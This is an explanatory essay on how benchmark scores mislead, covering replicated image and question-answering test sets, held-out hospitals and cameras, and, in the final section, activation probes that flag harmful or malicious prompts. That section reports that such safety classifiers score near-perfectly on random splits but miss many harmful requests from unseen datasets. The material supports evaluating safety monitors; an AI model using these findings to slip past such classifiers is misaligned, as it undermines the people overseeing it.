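If all the images become harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same distance on the probit scale (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution). That distance amounts to few percentage points near 100% accuracy and many at lower accuracies. The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The best model, VGG and the weakest model lost 2.9, 8.1 and 15.4 percentage points, which are 0.45, 0.44 and 0.50 on the probit scale. Slightly harder images would therefore produce a steep slope of new accuracy against original accuracy, even without overfitting or special robustness in the best models. Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration, but it agrees with their conclusion that the distribution gap caused most of the drop.

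### Selection frequency

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues measured how hard images were for people using selection frequency, the fraction of workers who tick an image when asked for its class. It is high for photos of African elephants and lower for photos of nails, because workers often confused the fastener with fingernails. The researchers mixed some old validation images into the grids they showed workers, so the same people judged both old and new images.

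They used these judgments to build three versions of the new test from the same pool of candidates. For the main version, they sorted the old images of each class into five bins by selection frequency, then chose new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that bin. The second version uses images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third uses the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

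| Version | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten most selected | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Networks score slightly higher on the version made of the easiest images than on the original test set. All three versions contain correctly labelled photos from the same website, but average accuracy varies by 14 points across them. That is about the difference between the best and worst networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similar ones. The same team could have reported a large drop or a small rise by changing one selection rule.

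Models scored 12 points lower on the matched version than on the original test set, even though the matched version should have been slightly easier. Its images had a mean selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching explains much of this. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured frequency could be well above or below its true frequency, the one a very large number of workers would give. These errors average out over all images, but not over images chosen for their measured frequency.

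They give an analogy with coins. Suppose you have a pile of coins that always land heads, and you want to find matching coins in a pile of fair ones. You flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. About one in a thousand will. The coins you keep match the first pile perfectly on your measurement, but they are still fair, which only new flips would reveal.

Many of the Flickr candidates were poor images because nobody had filtered them, whereas the ImageNet images had already passed a filter. If eight of ten workers select each of two images, one from Flickr and one from ImageNet, the Flickr image is more likely to have scored that high by chance.

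Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of this bias in a simplified case. They assume that the true frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has mean α/(α + β), and that those of the ImageNet images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which has a higher mean. After n workers have judged each candidate, the researchers rebuilding the test set accept candidates at rates that make the measured frequencies match ImageNet's.

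1. To get a match, they must accept a candidate that k workers ticked with probability proportional to k + α. This is how much more common k ticks are among ImageNet images than among candidates, up to a constant.
2. A candidate with true frequency s gets ns ticks on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α.
3. Multiplying the candidates' distribution by s gives the shape of ImageNet's distribution, and multiplying it by the constant α leaves it as it was. The new test set is therefore a mixture of the two.

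With the weights worked out, the true frequencies in the new set follow

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the new set is a mixture with weight 10/14 (0.714) on ImageNet and 4/14 (0.286) on the unfiltered pool. ImageNet's mean frequency is 3/5 = 0.600 and the pool's is 2/4 = 0.500, so the new set's true mean is 0.714 × 0.600 + 0.286 × 0.500 = 0.571. The researchers would measure 0.600 and think they had matched ImageNet. The true mean would be 0.591 with 40 workers and 0.543 with three.

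To see whether this had happened in practice, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in ImageNet-V2, and some of the old images, to 40 new workers. The workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than before, probably because they screened their workers and put more good images in each grid. More importantly, the new images had gone from 2 points ahead of the old ones to about 5 points behind.

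The original annotations also show signs of this bias, so the evidence for it does not rest only on this comparison, which the change of workers might make suspect. When Engstrom and colleagues matched images using five of the original workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14. When they chose images using half of the annotations and checked them with the other half, the mean frequency fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

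They then estimated how models would score on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true frequencies as the original ones. Reweighting the images by the 40-worker measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. But measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, so some of the same bias remains. The jackknife, a general-purpose correction for this kind of bias, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points, which is their main estimate.

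The exact figure depends on the statistical model, but all three methods remove at least half of the gap. The remaining gap may also be too high. Engstrom and colleagues didn't model differences in how many images each worker ticks, which probably hides more of the same bias. Also, all the images had satisfied the recent workers, but only the old ones had satisfied the original workers too.

The correction also lowers the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 ± 0.05 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it's no longer clear that gains on the old test came with larger gains on the new one. A slope of 1 still gives no sign of growing overfitting, but it is weaker evidence against growing overfitting than a slope clearly above 1.

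Models score 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test set. About 8 of those points are there because the new images were harder than intended, so treating the whole drop as inflation of the old score exaggerates the inflation by a factor of about three. The same thing could happen with a safety test rebuilt by matching how many annotators called each prompt harmful, if most of the new candidates are borderline.

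Other researchers have looked for more concrete differences between the old and new images. Many photos show several objects, but ImageNet accepts only one label per photo. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) re-scored 315 models, allowing for several valid labels, and the gap shrank substantially. They cite an estimate that 34.4% of ImageNet-V2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 30.0% of the old ones. Those extra images alone could explain at most 4.4 points of the gap. This explanation probably overlaps with selection frequency, since a worker can easily miss a small object in a busy photo. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) suggests that the later dates of the new photos may have contributed, although Recht and colleagues had expected such a short delay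 to matter little.

The remaining difference, whatever it is, seems small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,000 networks that differed only in the randomness of training. After removing the noise from the finite test set, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the original images, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on a test set of sketches. Nobody knows why unfamiliar images increase this variation, but on this measure ImageNet-V2 is much closer to the original than to the sketches.

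### The lost MNIST digits

Ruling out a constant amount of overfitting requires leftover data from the original collection. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recovered such data for MNIST, a 1990s benchmark of handwritten digits. MNIST's creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out the original image processing in enough detail to rebuild the lost digits from the source archive.

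Error rates were consistently a little higher on the recovered digits. A 1990s-style network went from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model went from 0.24% to 0.32%. Some of this may be chance, since the 0.82% figure has a margin of ±0.2 points. The two sets of digits also don't match perfectly, because nearly half of the original 10,000 came from 48 people. Still, 25 years of reuse seems to have inflated scores by a few tenths of a point at most.

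The old test also ranked the models almost perfectly. Yadav and Bottou explain that all models are tested on the same digits, so much of the luck in which digits were included cancels out when we compare two models. Suppose one model makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But if we estimate the first model's error rate on its own, the margin around its 2% is already ±0.5 points after only 50 experiments, too wide to distinguish it from the second model's 1.7%.

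### Repeating the procedure on other text

The image replications tried to keep everything the same. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure behind the SQuAD benchmark on its original source, Wikipedia, and then on three other sources. This separates the effect of repeating the procedure from the effect of changing the source. In SQuAD, a model reads a passage and answers a question by selecting a few words from it. The score, F1, measures the overlap between those words and the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

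For the first new test, the researchers took 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, in the versions online in about June 2016. They used the original code and instructions, and paid workers the original rate adjusted for inflation. They then did the same with passages from the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews to make three more tests. Each test has between about 7,900 and 10,100 questions. The researchers ran more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard on all four tests, in their original configurations. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test themselves, after practising on 500.

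| Source of the passages | Average model: loss in F1 | BERT: loss in F1 | People: loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia again | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

Repeating the procedure on Wikipedia lowered scores only a little. The slope was 0.92, so the better models lost slightly more, but the cause was probably that the new questions or reference answers were a bit worse, rather than mild overfitting. The best model, XLNet, and humans both started at 95.1 and lost about 2.7 points, and humans can't have overfitted to the old test through years of leaderboard submissions.

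The large losses came from changing the text. Models lost 14 points on Reddit passages and 17 on Amazon passages, whereas people lost only about 3, so the questions can't have become much harder in general. Miller and colleagues also compared the tests by answer type, question grammar and the reasoning required, and found that these explained little of the loss. It is still unclear what about the Reddit and Amazon passages caused the models to do so much worse.

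The old scores predicted the new ones fairly well even on other sources, but there were exceptions. XLNet, which ranked first on Wikipedia, lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores.

### Models trained on web-scale data

All of these experiments used models whose training data the researchers could inspect or at least describe. Recht and colleagues could compare each new image with its nearest neighbours in the training set and remove close copies. Nobody outside a frontier developer can do this for a model trained on a large part of the web. CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2 and the new SQuAD tests have also been public for years, and their photos and passages came from websites. A current model that scores equally well on an old benchmark and its replication may have been trained on both, while one that does worse on the replication may have been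 trained on more copies of the old benchmark.

The losses on Reddit and Amazon don't transfer directly to frontier models either. The SQuAD models had learned the task from questions about Wikipedia, so the other sources were clearly new to them. A model trained on plenty of Reddit posts and product reviews isn't tied to one source in the same way. Broader training did help some models in Miller and colleagues' study. Of several trained on six question-answering datasets, the best beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon. Many of the others showed little or no improvement, and all scored well below the people.

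Comparing many models can still reveal which ones were exposed to a benchmark, but only if most of them were not. SQuAD has a public development set and a hidden test set, and models' scores on the two agree closely except for three models, all of which had trained on the development set. If every current model had trained on a benchmark, the relationship between the two scores would shift for all of them and none would stand out.

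The bias from noisy matching doesn't depend on how a model was trained, so it can affect replications for current models too. Those replications also need items that can't have been in the models' training data, which is why GSM1k and the retro-holdouts, two replication efforts for language models, use newly written questions.

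## Tests that hold out a whole source

Rebuilding a test set is a lot of work, but an easier experiment is possible when a dataset records where each item came from, such as the hospital, camera or annotator. The developer keeps every item from one or more sources out of training, rather than splitting the items at random. The model then gets two scores, one on unused items from the training sources and one on items from the excluded sources. The first is an ordinary held-out score, and the gap between the two suggests how much of it depends on familiarity with the sources. The source can also be a whole dataset, as in the leave-one-dataset-out tests of safety classifiers in the next section.

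Such a test is only partly independent. The developer collected the held-out hospital's data along with the rest, so all of it usually shares the same labelling instructions, file format and filters.

### Recognising a dataset from one item

Familiarity with a source can help a model only if the source has detectable features. Torralba and Efros (2011) looked for such features in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known datasets to identify which dataset an image came from, then tested it on new images from the same twelve. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

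This is partly to be expected, because some of the datasets consist of street scenes and others of single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the game with only cars, cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a third small objects often blocked the view.

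Researchers have since built far larger and more varied datasets, but these are easy to tell apart too. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) used three collections of web images: YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the labelled training images, averaged 45.4%.

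As a control, Liu and He drew three fake "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which fake dataset each training image came from, but it did no better than chance on new images, like the classifier that compared two halves of a set of safety prompts. Liu and He also degraded the images from the real datasets, in case the network was relying on traces of file compression. It still identified the right dataset 78.1% of the time with heavy blurring, and 68.4% with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

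Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these checks missed the most important trace. The photos in the three collections differ in original size, and resizing them to one standard size leaves marks that a network can detect. To show this, they gave trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. When the textures were originally 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They then sorted real images into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images. They conclude that the datasets differ little in content.

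That 47% is probably too low, because a method that isn't given the dataset labels may sort the images by subject instead, such as animals, buildings and people. A simple classifier trained with those labels was right 66.9% of the time using the same description of each image's content. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had a model write a one-sentence caption for each image, then trained a classifier on the captions alone. It named the right dataset 63.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a network trained on the images themselves. The datasets therefore seem to differ both in what their images show and in how the images were processed.

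These signatures matter for a test if they predict the right answer, as in the earlier example where most of the harmful items came from one source. If every source has the same share of harmful prompts, recognising the source doesn't by itself help a classifier find them.

### Harder items or unfamiliar ones

Torralba and Efros also measured how much worse models perform when the dataset changes. They trained one classifier on each of six datasets to find images with cars, and scored the classifiers by average precision, which is 100 when every image with a car ranks above every image without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own datasets and 27.5 on the other five.

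The examples without cars also matter. When Torralba and Efros tested detectors against negative examples from all six datasets, instead of only those from each detector's own dataset, performance fell by about 20% for three of the datasets. The chatbot company in the invented example could have the same problem, since all its harmless requests come from its own ordinary traffic.

However, the same experiment shows why comparing a model's score on its own dataset with its score on others can mislead. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other five datasets. It scored higher on the others because two of them are very easy.

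Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, recommend keeping the test items fixed and changing the training data instead. Their argument is easiest to follow in symbols. Let $a_{A\to B}$ be the score of a model trained on source A and tested on source B. Then

$$a_{A\to A} - a_{A\to B} = (a_{A\to A} - a_{B\to B}) + (a_{B\to B} - a_{A\to B})$$

The left-hand side is the gap people usually report. The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the sources, measured by how well a model does on each source after training on it. The second bracket is the loss from training on the wrong source.

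In the ImageNet example, the classifiers trained on the other five datasets averaged 48.3 on their own test items. The first bracket is therefore 20.7 − 48.3 = −27.6, and the second is 48.3 − 33.9 = 14.4. The ImageNet classifier lost 14.4 points on the other datasets because it was trained on a different one, but their items were 27.6 points easier, so the reported gap was −13.2.

Measuring $a_{B\to B}$ requires enough labelled items from source B to train a model, and anyone who has those might not need the test. Where possible, Koh and colleagues compromise by adding some items from B to the training data and testing on the remaining items from B.

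Sometimes difficulty explains the whole gap. Koh and colleagues tested models on records of New York police stops. The models had to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one, and they did much worse for some locations and racial groups. Training specifically on those groups didn't help, so the researchers attribute the gap to noisier data, which may result from biased policing.

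### New hospitals, cameras and laboratory runs

Koh and colleagues' benchmark, WILDS, has ten datasets with changes of this kind. The table shows five of them.

| Task | New source | Inside score | Outside score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue in slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Name the animal in a photo | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Find heads of wheat in field photos | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
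| Identify the gene treatment of cells | Laboratory run | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Predict the next name in computer code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

For wheat and cells, the inside score was measured after adding some items from the test sources to the training data, so harder items can't explain those two gaps. The gaps in WILDS are larger than we should expect in general, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several others, including Amazon and Yelp reviews split by date or product category, where the drops were often modest.

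The tumour dataset consists of small squares from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the centre of a square contains any tumour, and half of the squares do. After training on three hospitals, it scored 93.2% on other squares from those hospitals' slides, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Earlier research suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

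An evaluator who tested only on the fourth hospital would have reported a drop of 8 points, and one who tested only on the fifth would have reported a drop of 23. Neither figure is typical of hospitals. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth as the test because its slides looked the most distinctive. The inside score is also inflated, because the squares used to compute it come from the same 30 slides as the training data.

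To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. So unfamiliarity accounts for about 12 points of the drop, plus or minus 7 because training runs varied a lot. The other 10 points or so could come from harder slides or the inflated inside score, or one slide may not be enough to learn from.

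The wildlife dataset has 203,029 photos from 323 motion-triggered cameras. Koh and colleagues trained on photos from 243 of the cameras. The inside test uses photos from those same cameras on different days, and the outside test uses photos from 48 others. They assigned cameras at random, so the new cameras should be about as difficult as the training cameras. The table reports F1, which combines the share of a species' photos that the model identifies with how often its identifications of that species are correct. They average F1 over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

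F1 fell by 16 points at the new cameras, but accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy depends mostly on the common categories, especially the third of photos with no animal in them. This result therefore matters much more to a conservation group that wants to track rare species than to one that only wants to discard empty photos.

On another 32 new cameras, the model had a higher F1 (37.4) than on those 48 but a lower accuracy (62.7%). A few dozen cameras are apparently too few to show how well the model does on new cameras in general, partly because each camera records a different mix of animals.

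The cell images come from a single company's automated laboratory, which ran the same experimental design 51 times. The task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. A model trained on some of the runs was right 29.9% of the time on others, compared with 39.8% when its training data included images from those runs. The laboratory tried to control temperature, humidity and concentrations, but small differences between runs still lowered accuracy by about 10 points. This suggests that even a team replicating its own dataset, with the same procedure in the same building, can produce a noticeably different one.

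### Questions from new writers

People who write test items also leave recognisable patterns in them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets written by paid workers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. A classifier could often recognise the most prolific writers from their questions. In CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for the top five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Adding the writer's identity to BERT's input raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%.

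Geva and colleagues then left some writers out of training, tested BERT on those writers' items, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, they left out five of the less active writers at a time. Accuracy was lower than on the random split in all five trials, by 12 to 23 points, though the individual figures are rough because each test had only about 45 to 130 questions.

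The other two datasets gave mixed results. On CommonsenseQA, the difference ranged from 10 points lower to 6 points higher. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it ranged from 5 points lower to 2 points higher. MNLI is much larger, with 402,517 examples from 380 writers, and its most active writers produced a smaller share of the examples.

Some writers also ask harder questions than others, so Geva and colleagues ran a check like the one with the extra tumour slide. For each of the most active writers, they moved between 10% and 30% of the writer's items into the training data and removed the same number of other items. Accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which means the model had been unfamiliar with the writers' style. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI. Geva and colleagues didn't repeat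 this for the less active writers, so difficulty may still explain part of the 23-point drop.

They recommend that different people write the training and test items. This is easy if a developer plans for it, but it can't fix a problem that all the writers share, such as an instruction sheet with three memorable examples.

### Splits designed to be hard

If a dataset doesn't record its sources, a developer can still make the test items unlike the training items. Søgaard and colleagues did this with long-sentence splits and adversarial splits. To make an adversarial split, they picked an item at random and held out its nearest neighbours as the test set, so that the training data covered that region poorly. The average squared difference between the result on a split and the result on new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for long-sentence splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits.

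A dataset's official split was no more reliable than a random one. When models predicted how much correction a machine translation needs, the typical error was 0.50 on the official test, 0.63 on random splits and 0.77 on the new sample. Søgaard and colleagues also note that differences between annotators could explain the drop in performance in only one of their seven tasks, labelling parts of speech. Holding out annotators would therefore have missed most of the problem.

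Splits can be much harder than this. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) trained models to detect hate speech, grouped posts by the models' internal representations, and held out whole groups for testing. On 22,317 Reddit posts, F1 for hateful posts was about 82% with random splits but mostly between 0 and 25% with their hardest split.

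Models trained on the harsh splits did about as well as others on separate test data, so the training data was still good enough to learn from. But the low scores poorly predict performance on a new forum, because Züfle and colleagues searched for a region where the model would fail, and the posts in it needn't resemble real traffic. They also found no obvious surface feature that explained which splits were hard, so a developer would struggle to tell from a low score which posts the model is likely to get wrong.

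### Scores that fall on a line

In the dataset replications, a model's score on the old test predicted its score on the new one quite well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reported that the same is often true when the source changes. Across many kinds of model, scores on the original source and on a new one fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other on the probit scale, as with the wildlife photos and satellite images in WILDS. Exceptions included the tumour slides and some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images.

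Koh and colleagues compared standard training with CORAL, Group DRO and IRM, three methods that should make a model less dependent on the sources of its training data.

| Training method | Wildlife F1, inside | Wildlife F1, outside | Tumour accuracy, inside | Tumour accuracy, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 | 31.0 | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 95.4 | 59.5 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 93.7 | 68.4 |
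| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 91.6 | 64.2 |

On the wildlife photos, the order is the same inside and outside except that the top two swap places. On the slides, CORAL has the highest inside score and the lowest outside score, 11 points below standard training. The inside scores are too close to rank given how much they varied between runs, which makes it hard to choose a model by them. Even among models that differed only in the randomness of training, scores at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Koh and colleagues note that some of these models did well both inside and outside, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them.

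Where scores on held-out splits and scores on new sources do follow a line, a developer can use a held-out split to choose the best available filter. But a customer who needs a filter that catches at least 95% of attacks can't rely on the held-out score, because a filter that clears 95% on the split may fall far below that on attacks from a new source.

A line can also be used to forecast an outside score. Suppose the chatbot company's two previous classifiers scored 90% and 95% on its own test, and 75% and 84% on an outside one. On the probit scale, the inside scores are 1.28 and 1.64 and the outside scores are 0.67 and 0.99, so the slope is about 0.88. A new classifier that scores 97% inside is at 1.88, so its forecast outside score is 0.99 + 0.88 × (1.88 − 1.64) = 1.20, or about 88%. The company would want many more than two earlier classifiers and would need a separate line for each outside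 test. The forecast could still fail if the new classifier relied on a shortcut that the old ones had not used.

### Hospitals that supplied no data

Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for a test at an institution that supplied no training data. Koh and colleagues describe an independent test set from another hospital, or at least from another scanner in the same hospital, as the gold standard. They add that many studies don't meet this standard, because data from several hospitals is hard to get.

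In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three US institutions. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on another institution's X-rays than on held-out X-rays from their own. A network trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

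Part of the reason was a shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. To see how much this could help, imagine equal numbers of X-rays from each and a classifier that only recognises the institution. About 97% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and so do 40% of those without. If we pick one of each at random:

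- The classifier ranks the pair correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other isn't, which happens 0.97 × 0.60 = 58% of the time.
- Both come from the same institution about 41% of the time, and then the classifier has to guess, which adds another 20%.

A classifier that uses no information about the lungs therefore has an AUC of about 0.79. Zech and colleagues got 0.86 using the real numbers of X-rays.

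The researchers also tested this explanation by resampling the X-rays. When both institutions had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well at Indiana as on its own held-out data. When the researchers made the rates differ tenfold, the held-out score rose but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the held-out score was inflated, because the resampling changed only how well the source predicted the answer.

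A commercial example is a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that they said Epic had reported. At the threshold they used, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Each hospital could choose a different threshold, but that wouldn't change the AUC. Some of the gap in AUC may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and decided when it began.

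Drops like these are common but not always large. A 2022 systematic review by Alice Yu and colleagues covered 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology that had both internal and external results. Performance was lower on the external data for 81% of them. For about half, the drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter it was at least 0.10. These figures cover only algorithms with published external tests, so they may not be representative.

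### Different patients or a different procedure

A model may score lower at a new hospital because the patients are different, even if no shortcut inflated its old score. Koh and colleagues mention that some hospitals see older or sicker people, and that some cancers are more common in some places. The score can also change just because the disease is rarer at the new hospital.

This is easiest to see with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If a model catches a fraction s of the real cases and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, and a fraction p of all patients have the disease, then

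$$\text{precision} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

In Michigan, about 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The sepsis model caught 33% of those cases and wrongly flagged about 17% of the other stays, so its precision was about 13%. At a hospital where 20% of stays involved sepsis, the same model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have a precision of 33%. The increase would come entirely from the higher share of stays with sepsis, with no change in the model or data collection.

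An evaluator can rule out this explanation by balancing the classes. Koh and colleagues did so with the tumour slides, so the 23-point drop can't be due to rarer tumours. Differences in the kinds of patients are harder to remove because they often come with differences in equipment and labelling. In Zech and colleagues' data, for example, the institution with the most pneumonia also had its own scanners and image processing. Resampling equalised the rate of pneumonia across institutions, but it could not remove other differences between their patients.

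### Testing where the model will work

Because hospitals differ so much, some researchers think a single external test is the wrong requirement. Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace external validation. In their view, each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards, because results from another city, good or bad, are weak evidence of how the model will perform locally.

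The tumour slides support the first half of this argument. A hospital that relied on the 84.9% from one outside test would have been badly misled if its own slides resembled the fifth hospital's. Repeated testing is also sensible because hospitals change. Koh and colleagues cite one study in which performance dropped after a switch to a new electronic records system, and note that the COVID-19 epidemic changed the mix of chest X-rays.

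But local validation needs labelled local data, which a small hospital may not have. Even 100 labelled cases leave a margin of error of up to about 14 points, by the earlier figures. A buyer can also use external tests to decide which models are worth trying, and tests at several hospitals can reveal that a model depends on something other than the disease, such as the scanner used. A hospital that tests only on its own patients may not discover this until it changes scanners.

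## Safety classifiers tested on datasets they were not trained on

A safety classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the text or check it more closely. An activation probe computes this score from the main model's activations. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its layers. A simple probe takes one such list h, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

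$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training only has to find the weights w and the constant b. The developer then picks the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

### Datasets with only one answer

Training a safety classifier requires both harmful and harmless examples, which tend to come from different datasets. The harmful ones might come from a published list of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from a collection of office emails, which usually contains no harmful requests. In the chest X-ray example, different rates of pneumonia at two institutions were enough to inflate the held-out score. The difference is larger in safety data, where many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label an example correctly by recognising which dataset it came from.

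Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes in the simplest case, training them on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, Alpaca, a set of instructions for chatbots. On the 20% of items held out from training, the probes were at least 98% accurate. The researchers then tested probes on three datasets from other sources, using seven language models and two choices of harmful training data. The probes correctly passed 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in Dolly, but caught only 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

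Random guessing would do better than that. One plausible reason is that the probe learned to tell questions from instructions, since one of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists of instructions. Such a probe would classify harmful instructions as harmless.

Follow-up experiments support this kind of explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests innocent while keeping their sentence structure. Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8% to 37% of the innocent versions as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the innocent versions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also responded to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

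The researchers also found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the held-out items. This shows that the held-out test was easy, but it doesn't show that the probes solved it the same way.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers usually train on more than two datasets, which should make it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Merging one very small dataset into a similar one left 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless prompts and six both.

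Fomin tested probes in three ways. The first was cross-validation, which means shuffling all the data, dividing it into five parts, and testing on each part after training on the other four. The second used the official held-out splits that came with six of the datasets. The third was leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), which means training on all the datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

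With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on the official splits and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which uses datasets excluded from training. Given one harmless and one malicious prompt, the probe rated the harmless one more likely to be malicious about 4 times in 1,000 in cross-validation and 88 times in 1,000 under LODO.

The gap between cross-validation and LODO was 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Google's Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models from Alibaba. All four models scored between 0.996 and 0.999 in cross-validation, so a developer could not have told from those scores that probes on the Qwen models transfer much worse.

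For the six datasets with official splits, Fomin also compared accuracy on each dataset with and without that dataset's own examples in training.

| Dataset | Malicious share, % | Held-out split, % | Left out of training, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
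| deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
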